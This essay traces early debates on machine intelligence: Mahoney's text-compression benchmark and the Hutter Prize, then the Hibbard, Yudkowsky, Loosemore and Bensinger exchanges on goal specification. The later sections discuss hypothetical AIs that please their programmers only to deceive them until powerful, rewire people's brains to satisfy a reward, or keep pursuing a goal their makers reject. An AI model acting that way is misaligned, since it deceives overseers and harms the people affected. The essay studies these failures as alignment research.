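Suppose a question has two possible answers. People give the first 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, and the judge knows this, so J = L. With logarithms to base 2, the human's answers surprise the judge by an average of 0.7 × log(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log(1/0.3), or about 0.88 bits. A machine that always gives the first answer surprises the judge by only log(1/0.7), or about 0.51 bits, so it wins even though it doesn't answer as people do. The example shows why Mahoney thought a machine could pass without copying people exactly, though a real judge might become suspicious of someone who always gives the most common answer.

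This shortcut fails in compression. If a compressor assigns a text x the probability M(x), the best code for x is −log M(x) bits long, so more probable texts get shorter codes. The average length over human text is smallest when M = L. The machine in the example gave the second answer a probability of zero, so it would need an infinitely long code whenever a person chose that answer. Mahoney concluded that perfect compression is harder than the Turing test.

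Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, explained how a perfect predictor would take the test. Suppose a machine can compute P(s), the probability that people would write any given string of text s. For a question q, which can include the whole conversation so far, and a possible answer a,

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

The machine then picks its answers with these probabilities, which are the same as the human's. Mahoney first assumed that the human and the judge would use language exactly the same way. He then argued that dropping this assumption only helps the machine, because a judge has to allow for differences between people and will miss some of the machine's mistakes.

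Predicting text well requires knowledge as well as grammar. To fill the gap in "Roses are ___", a program needs much the same knowledge as it would to answer "What are roses?" Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, gives a longer example in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the FAQ for the Hutter Prize, a competition he funds. He removed twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML, two formats for web documents. A reader who knows no English could guess that some of the missing words repeat others nearby. An English speaker could supply "represented" and "two", but probably only someone who knows these formats would supply "attribute values".

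Mahoney said that compression consists of two jobs, prediction and coding, and that people can do only the first. This was his reply to the objection that people are good at language but very bad at compressing files. Coding is easy for a computer. The usual method, arithmetic coding, divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible next character, with widths equal to the predicted probabilities. The program picks the segment for the character that actually comes next, divides that segment in the same way for the following character, and continues to the end of the text. It then stores the shortest binary number inside the final segment. A character with a predicted probability of 1/2 adds one bit to this number, and a character with a probability of 1/1024 adds ten. To recover the text, the program makes the same predictions, draws the same segments and checks which ones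 contain the number.

Mahoney was less sure that a program could learn to predict this well from text alone, and in 2006 he called it an open question. Hibbard thought words alone could not teach a program about horses, but Mahoney suspected that anything that can be tested in words can also be learned from them. For example, a blind person can say the sky is blue, because somebody has told them.

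### One gigabyte of Wikipedia

In 2006 Mahoney set up a public benchmark that ranks programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia, as it stood that March. Almost every character in the file takes up one byte, or eight bits. Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had asked people to guess a text one character at a time, and their guesses implied that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney simulated this game with models whose predictions he knew, and settled on about 1. At that rate the file would shrink to

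10^9 characters × 1 bit ÷ 8 bits per byte = 125,000,000 bytes

or 125 megabytes, an eighth of its original size. Mahoney chose a gigabyte because he reckoned that a person takes in about that much language in a lifetime of reading, writing, talking and listening.

The table compares some compression results with the two estimates of human prediction. Bellard's *NNCP* gives the sizes for gzip and xz, two everyday compression programs. The next three programs led the ranking in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* in March 2026, and Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) reported the most recent result. All the compressed sizes include the software needed to unpack the file.

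| Program or estimate | Megabytes | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 | 2.58 |
| xz | 197.4 | 1.58 |
| Mahoney's estimate for English | 125 | 1.00 |
| fx2-cmix | 110.4 | 0.88 |
| cmix | 108.2 | 0.87 |
| nncp | 107.3 | 0.86 |
| tufazip | 105.4 | 0.84 |
| Shannon's lowest estimate | 75 | 0.60 |

Cmix and fx2-cmix descend from PAQ, a series of programs Mahoney began in 2000. They run many small statistical models at once, each using a different part of the preceding text, and a small neural network learns how much weight to give each one. Fabrice Bellard's nncp is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. So is tufazip, which took second place when Tommy He submitted it in September 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that by late November a dozen hybrid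 programs could beat tufazip's score, though none relied on a neural network alone.

These programs share an objective with language models as well as an architecture. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that the loss developers minimise in pretraining is the length of the compressed text in bits, divided by the number of tokens. Anyone who pretrains a language model is therefore building a text compressor, even if they never use it to compress a file. Tommy He cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that the better a language model compresses text from outside sources, the higher it tends to score on tests of other abilities.

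Hutter first used a tenth of the same file for his prize, and later all of it. Winners receive a share of a nominal 500,000 euros equal to the percentage by which they improve on the record. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll improved on it by 1.59 per cent with fx2-cmix in September 2024, so they received 1.59 per cent of that sum. According to the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Hutter had paid out 29,945 euros in total when their record still stood. Programs must run on a single processor core without a graphics chip, in under 10 gigabytes of memory. These limits exclude nncp and also tufazip, which needs two Nvidia B200 chips for about a week. Since fx2-cmix set its record, the developer of *cmix-obias* has prepared another entry from the same family.

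Both contests count the size of the unpacking program, including any trained model inside it. Without this rule, a contestant could store the Wikipedia text in the program and submit an empty file. But the rule also excludes large language models. The best compressed file is about 105 megabytes, so a model bigger than that could not take the lead even if it predicted every character perfectly. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes up two gigabytes, twice the size of the original file.

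*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a critique of the rules, describes a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The larger model would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings made up for the extra terabyte. On Mahoney's gigabyte of text, it would save 1.25 megabytes.

Nncp and tufazip get round the rule by learning while they compress. Tufazip has 163 million parameters but starts from a much smaller trained model that fits into 4.33 megabytes. It predicts a stretch of text, compresses it, adjusts its parameters and moves on to the next. The unpacking program recovers the text in the same order and makes the same adjustments, so nobody has to store the finished network. However, this limits the network to what it can learn from one gigabyte of text, plus whatever the small starting model provides.

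### How the prediction came out

Mahoney's main claim has two fair readings. The broader one is that a program that learns to predict text will pick up the knowledge it needs to answer questions, without eyes or ears and without anybody typing in the facts. He was right about this. The first widely used chatbots learned almost entirely from text, and they could discuss horses quite sensibly. Hibbard's view about grounding could still be right only if "reason intelligently" meant something that no written conversation would reveal.

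The stricter reading of Mahoney's claim is that prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test. The evidence so far tends to support that claim. Today's chatbots can hold long, fluent conversations, but their developers trained them further after pretraining, so their success doesn't show what prediction can do by itself. A network that has only been pretrained tends to answer a question with more questions. Mahoney's formula partly deals with this because q can be an interview transcript, where an answer is the most likely thing to follow a question. The test is also hard to run fairly on chatbots trained to say that they are machines.

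The benchmark was less successful as a sign of how close AI was. Mahoney wrote in 2006 that if a program could compress the file as well as a human can predict it, "we will have solved the problem of building a language model". By July 2019 a program called phda9 had compressed it to 116.7 megabytes, well below his figure of 125 for the human level, but phda9 clearly didn't have a human's command of language. One reason for the mismatch is that about a quarter of the file consists of tables, links and other formatting, much of which is easier to predict than prose. The human level may also be lower than 125, since Shannon's lowest estimate would put it at 75 megabytes, which no program has come near.

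In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) doubts that anyone knows how the winning programs compress text so well. They might be learning what the text means, or only how Wikipedia's editors format it. The prize's rules let contestants tune a program so closely to the contest's one Wikipedia file that it fails on every other file.

Mahoney also gave a mistaken reason for keeping the file small. He thought that with much more text, a program could count how often each sentence occurs instead of learning grammar and meaning, which would lead to inferior models. Developers later trained on thousands of times more text, and the models got much better. He was right about what to train a machine to do, but he badly underestimated how much text it would take. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* makes a related complaint, that in twenty years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

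### A network of specialists

Mahoney's 2008 design grew out of his master's thesis of ten years earlier. The design described a network of computers, or peers, that would belong to many people. No single peer would need to be very intelligent, as long as messages reached peers with knowledge of the subject. In July 2011 Mahoney explained the protocol, which he called CMR, to members of the AGI list and a related group.

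Suppose that someone wants to know why their pear tree has orange spots.

1. They type the question into a program that looks like email without a "to" box. The program adds the time and a digital signature, which lets others check who sent the message, and passes it to some other peers. The message is in ordinary English and anyone can read it.
2. A peer that receives the message first checks whether it already has a copy, or whether its own name is on the list of senders. In either case it discards the message, which stops messages from going round in circles.
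3. Otherwise the peer compares the question with messages it has stored from its neighbours, and forwards it to the neighbours whose messages were most similar. Matching words would do at first. A better peer would estimate the mutual information between two messages, meaning how much one of them helps to predict the other.
4. Peers that often send messages about fruit trees receive more of them in return, so they build up a store of knowledge and become specialists. One of these, which may be a program or a person, recognises a fungus called pear rust and replies.
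5. The gardener's program ranks the replies that arrive. It uses the gardener's earlier messages to guess what is relevant, and it considers the senders' reputations. If the gardener trusts one peer and that peer vouches for another, the second gains some trust too.

The network would have no central index like a search engine's. Each peer would know about some topic and about other peers with similar topics, so nobody could block a message by controlling just a few machines. Demski, one of the people on the list, asked how a peer would decide where to send an update. Mahoney said that even if every peer sent two copies to others at random, the message would reach everyone in a time proportional to log n, where n is the number of peers. In a network of a million, that is roughly twenty steps. (He was slightly too optimistic. Some copies would go to peers that already had one, and about a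 fifth of the network would never receive the message.)

Peers would do this work for money. Since they rank messages before passing them on, they could charge senders for a higher ranking, as a website charges for advertising. A peer that had earned a good reputation by providing useful information could charge more, so Mahoney expected people to compete for reputation even on a network full of hostile strangers.

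Mahoney's own part in this would have been small. He compared it to designing the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the standards behind the web. He said one person did that in six weeks, while everyone else built the web itself. He called routing "an AI problem" and was happy to let the market decide whether Cyc, text compression or some other method would solve it.

### Where the knowledge would come from

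Mahoney thought so many people would have to take part because AGI would be extremely expensive. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls estimating in 2013 that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion. Most of the money would go towards collecting one gigabit of knowledge from each person, at the speed people can speak or type.

The arithmetic is reasonable, even though the figure sounds absurd. At one bit per character, a gigabit is a billion characters. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute would need about 18,500 hours to say that much, or nine years of full-time work. Dividing $1 quadrillion among the seven billion people alive in 2013 gives about $140,000 each, which is less than $8 an hour. The weak point is the assumption that everyone has to be interviewed from scratch. People know many of the same things, and they had already written down a great deal of what they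 knew. Developers of language models later used that text.

Mahoney also argued that an AI shut off from the world could not gain much by rewriting itself, which would rule out the cheaper route that Yudkowsky's institute hoped for. One way to see why uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Suppose an AI rewrites itself n times without any input from outside. Anyone who has the original can reproduce the latest version by running the original and stopping it after n rounds, so they need only the original and the number n:

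K(version n) ≤ K(version 0) + log n + a small remainder

With logarithms to base 2, a billion rounds of self-improvement add about 30 bits plus the remainder, far less information than this paragraph contains. Anything else the AI learns has to come from outside.

The inequality is correct, but it limits information rather than skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and became far better than any human by playing against itself. It received almost no outside information but learned to make much better use of what it had. An AI sealed off from the world could not work out the population of France, but it might become very good at mathematics or programming. Mahoney had shown that even very simple programs can improve themselves recursively, so his argument is about the facts that such a program would lack. Lacking those facts is still a serious problem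 for an AI that has to do everybody's job.

### Objections on the list

Mahoney had said that information has negative value on average, because reading and storing it costs something. Abram Demski, who later worked at MIRI, asked why peers would then pass messages to one another instead of deleting them. Mahoney answered that this was only an average, that some information is valuable to some people, and that the cost is much greater for humans, whose time is worth far more than disk space.

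Demski also doubted that similarity was a good guide to what people want. Someone who posts a short essay might enjoy seeing a few others like it, but not hundreds, and would rather hear from experts. Mahoney called this a good point. He said that a peer could store many similar messages in little space by compressing them, but admitted that people would still have to read them at full length. He left it to the peers to select the messages worth reading, and expected the market to reward those that did it well.

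The hardest question was whether a few large companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would control what people see. Mahoney wanted a network that prevented this. Demski expected large organisations to run a few big "mixers", and most users to send everything to these to save themselves the trouble of deciding where each message should go. Mahoney conceded that big companies would keep the advantage of their reputations, but said they would lose their head start in content and fast updates because every peer could get the same messages.

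Demski asked how the system would encourage small players. Mahoney replied, "Just like anyone can start a website or a blog now." This is a weak answer, since he had just complained that small search engines could not compete with large ones on the web. Anyone can join an open protocol, but most of the traffic can still go to a few members. A handful of companies now own the strongest language models.

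### Mahoney's look back

Mahoney never built the network. In a retrospective published on Christmas Day 2025, he says he worked on language modelling and compression instead because of the cost. He thinks the size of the job may be obvious by now, because "we have had AI for 3 years" without much effect on employment. This is weak evidence for the estimate, because three years is a short time in which to automate nearly all human work, which is what the estimate covered.

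He is proud of the 1999 claim but also apologises for it, regretting his "tiny contribution" to the future he now expects. He writes that he and others "focused on the wrong risks" by worrying about a singularity that nobody could control. He still believes that people can't control something much more intelligent than themselves, since control requires prediction. But he no longer thinks of human intelligence as a single threshold for machines to cross, because computers have long been better than people at some tests and worse at others.

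When Mahoney designed the network, he was mostly concerned with performance and reliability, and wanted to avoid single points of failure. Now he worries about "a few billionaires" who control everything people see online, and thinks it is too late to do anything about it. His greatest fear is that AI will give people whatever they ask for. He expects most people to live alone with machines for company and stop having children, so that the world's population peaks at nine billion around the middle of the century and then falls rapidly.

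## Exact goals or a machine that understands us: the exchange of 2001 to 2014

Mahoney ended up fearing machines that give people whatever they ask for. Others on the lists had argued since the early 2000s about whether a powerful machine would do what its makers meant or only what they had managed to build into it. This is the problem of goal specification, or how to state what people want in a form that a machine will act on. Yudkowsky thought this problem was very hard and expected a small mistake to be fatal. Hibbard, and later Loosemore, expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to avoid such mistakes.

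### Hibbard: a machine rewarded by human happiness

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, began with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Hibbard thought such laws would always be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He compared the laws to expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, which had not produced intelligence. He wanted to give the machine the right motives instead, so that it would have no reason to look for loopholes.

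Hibbard proposed that researchers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into a far more intelligent machine as the source of its reward. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing, and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and count those predictions as part of its reward. Hibbard called the resulting motive "unconditional love for all humans".

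Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. If nine people have a happiness of 8 and a tenth has a happiness of 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. A machine that maximised average happiness might therefore favour the deaths of unhappy people. Hibbard's model for the machine was a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where they need it. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own, not even a desire for human company, in case people preferred to be alone.

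In May 2003 Hibbard turned the plan into a draft regulation. Yudkowsky had challenged anyone who wanted governments to regulate AI to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations a second, must have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. Experts on human behaviour would train the part of the machine that recognised happiness.

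### Mannequins and smiley faces

Yudkowsky replied on SL4 the same day. He wrote that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's rule with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that had happy faces and voices. The rule would appear to work as long as the machine couldn't replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. Until then, making real people happy would be its best way to get reward, so tests would not reveal the problem.

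Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had described a reflex, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent machine would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. The model would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby's love for its mother starts with warmth, milk and smiles, and becomes richer as the baby learns. Hibbard added that he cared about the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

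The example doesn't quite answer the objection. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so the tape recorder didn't tempt him. His machine would start with a reward for the sound, and he assumed that concern for the person would develop from that.

The quarrel resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan. In it, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser better than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, his public summary of the dispute, Hibbard (2006) objected more bluntly that Yudkowsky had assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell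 a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered, "The AI *is* the code." Anything in the machine that could notice a silly instruction, he argued, would itself have to come from the program. He thought people who trusted the machine not to be fooled were mistakenly picturing somebody inside it who would read the programmers' instructions and object to silly ones. Smileys seem stupid to us, he said, because we measure stupidity by distance from what we want.

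He also explained why the problem wouldn't show up in training. A young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for counting one as a smile. Once it can make them, it makes trillions, and these tiny smiles outnumber its programmers' frowns.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had made a similar mistake for some years, and Hibbard was defending something close to the position that Yudkowsky had given up. In a September 2000 email to the Extropians, Yudkowsky had written about a superintelligence that reprograms itself, "If it's smart enough, then it won't make mistakes." He thought that if it wasn't smart enough, it would realise this and help people add safeguards.

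### Telling things apart and sorting them

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that reinforcement learning had to fail at intelligence or at friendliness, since the smiley example seemed to mix the two. Yudkowsky said he meant friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, since any program can tell two different pictures apart by comparing them bit by bit. But whether the program puts them in the same class is a separate question, because the pictures alone don't determine how the program's owner wants them classified.

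Suppose the training examples are three smiles, labeled positive, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labeled negative. The machine later encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smileys. A rule that counts the smileys as smiles fits all the training examples, and so does a rule that excludes them. More computing power won't show which rule the trainer intended.

In August 2008, Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, put numbers on this. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is any rule that answers yes or no for every image, there are

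2^(2^65,536)

possible concepts. A smaller case is easier to follow. An image of four pixels can take 2^4 = 16 forms, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 concepts. Every image the trainer labels halves the number of concepts that still fit. After ten labels, 2^6 = 64 are left. For any image that the trainer has not labelled, 32 of these concepts answer yes and 32 answer no. The labels alone therefore give no information about new images. To get any further, a learner has to favour some concepts over others, such as simpler ones, and its preferences (its inductive bias) may differ from the trainer's.

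Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army whose source he had never found. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second hundred photographs had the same flaw, so they couldn't reveal it. Yudkowsky said that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake.

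Hibbard objected to the comparison. He had never proposed using the kind of network the army used, and he thought of reinforcement learning as a general framework that many algorithms could fit, including some that nobody had invented. In his last reply to Yudkowsky, he pointed out that people agree about most classifications, which is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. Some cases would be borderline, he said, but nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley isn't a human being.

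This answer is better than Yudkowsky allowed. There are so many possible concepts that a learner needs some bias, but that bias need not be unlike ours. Children face the same range of concepts and still come to agree on what a dog is. Yudkowsky himself called the problem "unpatchable" rather than unsolvable, meaning that it needed a deep solution instead of a series of small fixes.

Yudkowsky's better argument was that some categories depend on what we want to use them for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard would not count her, because he knew what he wanted his machine to do. New technology also creates cases that can't be settled from old examples. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose feeding tube became the subject of a long court battle. A machine could not learn from pictures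 of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether removing the tube was murder, since nobody there had needed to consider the question.

### What the category covers and what the machine wants

Yudkowsky's smiley-face example combines two claims. The first is that the machine would learn the wrong category and count a molecular smiley face as a smile. The second is that it would pursue that category even if it knew its makers had wanted something else.

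*Magical Categories* separates them near the end. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds completely, so that the machine's concept of a smile covers exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The machine would get its smiles by pleasing its programmers while it was weak, but once it was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies, even though it had classified every face correctly.

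One reader thought even this was too optimistic about the machine's early years. If the machine valued every smile equally and could foresee making astronomical numbers of them later, the few it got from its programmers would hardly matter to it, and it would please them mainly to deceive them. A machine with the wrong goal might therefore behave well because it had no better way to earn its reward yet or because it was pretending, and its makers could find it hard to tell which.

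Hibbard's charge of contradiction applies only to the first claim, about categories. Even there, it doesn't fit his own original design, in which a simple machine learned to recognise happiness and its makers then fixed the result in place. A brilliant planner can be attached to a crude recogniser, and the 2001 plan risked producing that combination. Hibbard had partly addressed this in a 2004 paper, in which the recogniser kept learning from people for as long as the machine ran, and in 2006 he repudiated the hard-wired version. But Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two versions. He thought that if people's agreement defined happiness, the machine would manufacture things that resembled people agreeing.

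Hibbard thought it unfair to attack a weak version of his idea, so he set out conditions for a strong one. The machine would recognise emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and gain nothing just by changing the number of people. It would also understand what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another. Yudkowsky called these conditions "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

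Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, took Yudkowsky's side with a simpler example, in which the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise that as long-term life satisfaction, and neither would the machine. He asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something Powell could see they wouldn't want. "Because *I* care about what people say they want," Powell replied, whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard said the machine would take what people say into account, because speech is a large part of how they express their emotions.

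This exchange is closer to the real disagreement than the smiley-face example is, because Powell grants that the machine understands people. In Hibbard's answer, objections count against a plan only as signs of unhappiness, so a machine could remove them by changing the people who object.

Hibbard eventually recognized this problem himself, conceding in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and said that a new paper of his replaced the idea. He still denied that his machine would have made smiley faces, but called that argument "moot" now that he had admitted the true error.

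The two errors are different, as he said, since a machine that alters people has not mistaken anything for a human being. But his admission supports Yudkowsky's second claim, because the machine would recognise satisfaction correctly, satisfy people by its own measure, and still do something its makers would hate.

### The burning building

Yudkowsky had already described this sort of failure without any learning in it. In November 2007, Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He has a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. It turns back time again and again until it gets an outcome that it accepts, and its user sets the chance of a reset for each outcome. The new odds of an outcome are

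ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

compared with the same product for the alternatives. For a fair coin with a reset probability of 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, this gives 0.5 × 0.01 against 0.5 × 0.99, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

The Outcome Pump doesn't understand English, so the man shows it a photograph of his mother and programs it to reset less often the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

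To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a firefighter would ordinarily have had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her 20 metres away, and an explosion a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing her 200 metres. If the man's setting makes the pump 100,000 times as likely to accept 200 metres as 20, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue. A powerful enough search finds outcomes like this one, which he never thought to exclude.

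Adding exceptions doesn't help much. If the man forbids explosions, his mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an emergency button for users who regret their wish, but it avoids almost any outcome in which someone presses the button, so a burning beam falls on the man as he reaches for it.

Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The man wanted his mother alive, uninjured and not terrified, and preferably the family dog alive too. How much he would give up for each of these depends on the rest of his values. A full description of those values must be finite, since the brain is finite, but Yudkowsky expected it to be long.

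The story shows convincingly that a short description of a goal can leave out most of what matters, but not that a machine could never learn the long description from people. After readers argued about what Yudkowsky had originally claimed, he added a note in May 2024 saying that the post was about how much one has to get a machine to want, not how much it could understand.

### A genie that knows but does not care

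Loosemore had meanwhile made an argument like Hibbard's in an article about AI going wrong while trying to make people happy. He thought a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be confused about so much else that it could never become powerful.

In 2013 Rob Bensinger answered him on LessWrong, setting up the argument as a dilemma. If a machine is too stupid to understand the instruction to be friendly, it is too stupid to be dangerous. If it does understand, its makers need only give the instruction. Bensinger thought this left out the possibility that the genie knows what you meant but doesn't care, which became a slogan on LessWrong.

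Much of Bensinger's case concerned the order of events. Yudkowsky's institute expected a seed AI to rewrite itself into a superintelligence. Programmers would have to give the seed its goals before it understood human values, and it would keep those goals as it grew. They couldn't ask the finished superintelligence how to program its own seed. They also couldn't just tell the seed to adopt their true values once it was clever enough to work them out. They would have to code that instruction in terms the seed could already act on, and a slight mistake would make it pursue something else.

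Bensinger also thought a program could be good enough at programming to improve itself long before it was any good at ethics. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a self-improving machine would have a reason to become more intelligent whatever its goals were, but a reason to become kinder only if it already cared about kindness. He agreed that making a machine care about what its programmers really meant would solve the problem, but he thought finding a way to do that was the hard part.

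All this is persuasive if a machine's goals are fixed before it understands people, but much less so if it can learn what people mean first. Bensinger's critics said that programmers could give a machine a rough goal, have it fill in the details as it learned English, and test it along the way.

### Loosemore: the feared machine is incoherent

Loosemore (2014) made the fullest attack on Yudkowsky's side in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is a machine that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet people at MIRI would call a machine superintelligent for having the same idea.

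Loosemore argued that a machine that forced people onto a dopamine drip to make them happy would contradict itself. To be unstoppable it would have to be extremely intelligent, so it would know a good deal about its own weaknesses. It would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that some of its probabilities are wrong, and that it has to cut searches short when more time might have changed the answer. When its makers protest that the drip is nothing like what they meant, it therefore has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, yet the machine in the story goes ahead with the plan.

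Loosemore called the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the idea that once the machine has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its own reasoning might have led it somewhere foolish. He thought no intelligent system could hold to the doctrine while also knowing how fallible it was. A machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. (A later version, Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, was more cautious and expected the machine to become "less unstable, and (probably) safer".)

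He thought his opponents missed this because they had one kind of AI in mind, which he called canonical logical AI. In this design, each symbol stands for something in the world. The machine combines symbols into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and breaks written goals into smaller ones. A utility function gives each possible state of the world a number, and the machine looks for the plan with the highest expected number. Nothing else in the machine will make up for a badly written goal.

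Loosemore's alternative was swarm relaxation, which uses a huge number of small units, most of which have no clear meaning individually. Weak constraints connect them, such as a slight pressure for one unit to be active when another is. The units keep adjusting until they satisfy as many constraints as they can, though never all. Goals work the same way as thoughts, so there is no single goal statement for the machine to misread. Loosemore took the idea from the neural-network research of the 1980s. He believed that human brains work this way, so he counted about seven billion working examples of the approach, while he knew of no generally intelligent machine based on logic.

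As a rough illustration, suppose a machine scores plans by adding up many small considerations. The drip gains 10 points for pleasure but loses 1 point on each of 200 others, such as choice, friendship, health and the fact that people are screaming, for a total of −190. A new public park gains 2 points for pleasure and loses nothing, so it scores higher. A machine that counts only pleasure would choose the drip. In the comments on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore gave the example of psychological manipulation. He argued that nobody would have to tell the machine that manipulation is a way of forcing people, because manipulation involves deception, which the machine would already connect with harm.

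He thought a disastrous plan could get through only if a great many constraints failed at once. The strength of this argument depends on whether the constraints fail independently. If each of 100 constraints has a 10 per cent chance of failing and none affects the others, the chance that all of them fail is 10^−100. If one error in training affects all of them, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent.

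Loosemore's other safeguard was checking code, a separate part of the program that compares plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something like this "an extremely good idea", but warned in 2011 that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with people before acting had rewired them before asking. The two men were describing different designs. A rule that the machine must ask first would prevent the rewiring if it applied to every action, but a score for satisfied programmers would not, because the machine could raise it by any means available.

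Sotala (2015) gave a sympathetic version of the case in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, imagining a programmer who tests a machine with a series of requests. The machine moves a red block, turns off the lights and writes a sonnet. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, it replies that this wouldn't scan. As the requests become vaguer, the machine needs to know more about what the programmer intends. It would be strange for a machine that had passed hundreds of these tests to misread the word "happiness" so badly.

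### Wrong about the facts or wrong about the goal

Loosemore's critics replied that he had confused beliefs with goals. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, nobody at MIRI believed in the doctrine. The feared machine would listen to the protests, update its beliefs and understand that its programmers now thought its goal was a mistake. It would carry on because they had programmed it to make people happy, not to do what the programmers wanted.

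The usual formula for a rational choice shows the difference. The machine picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a, evidence) × U(outcome)

where P is what the machine believes will happen and U is how much it values each outcome. A protest is evidence, so it can change any of the probabilities in P. If U measures only the level of dopamine in people's brains, no protest can change it. One commenter suggested that "goal infallibility" would be a better name for what Loosemore had noticed. A machine with the goal of doing what its programmers say will make people happy would listen to them when they said it had misunderstood. But nobody could persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

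Loosemore replied that the doctrine was only a name for the behaviour that MIRI's writers had described, in which a machine sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite overwhelming evidence against it. He also said that Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he had criticised, had readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the machines they were discussing. Another commenter noticed that Loosemore was using the name both for a machine that does something foolish because it thinks the action is right and for one that sees the action is foolish but is compelled to do it anyway. Loosemore saw no substantial difference between the two.

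The critics were right about the logic. The machine can know what its makers meant and pursue something else without contradicting itself, though it would contradict itself if it believed both that the drip is what they meant and that it isn't. The paper therefore does not show, as it claims to, that the feared machine is incoherent.

But Loosemore had a second argument that didn't depend on logic. He accepted that some planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the crazy behaviour, but he expected them to do so throughout their development, so a machine built on them would never learn enough about the world to outsmart anyone. Similarly, a commenter on *learning values versus learning knowledge* asked why anyone would build a machine that can learn about everything except what its own goals are supposed to mean.

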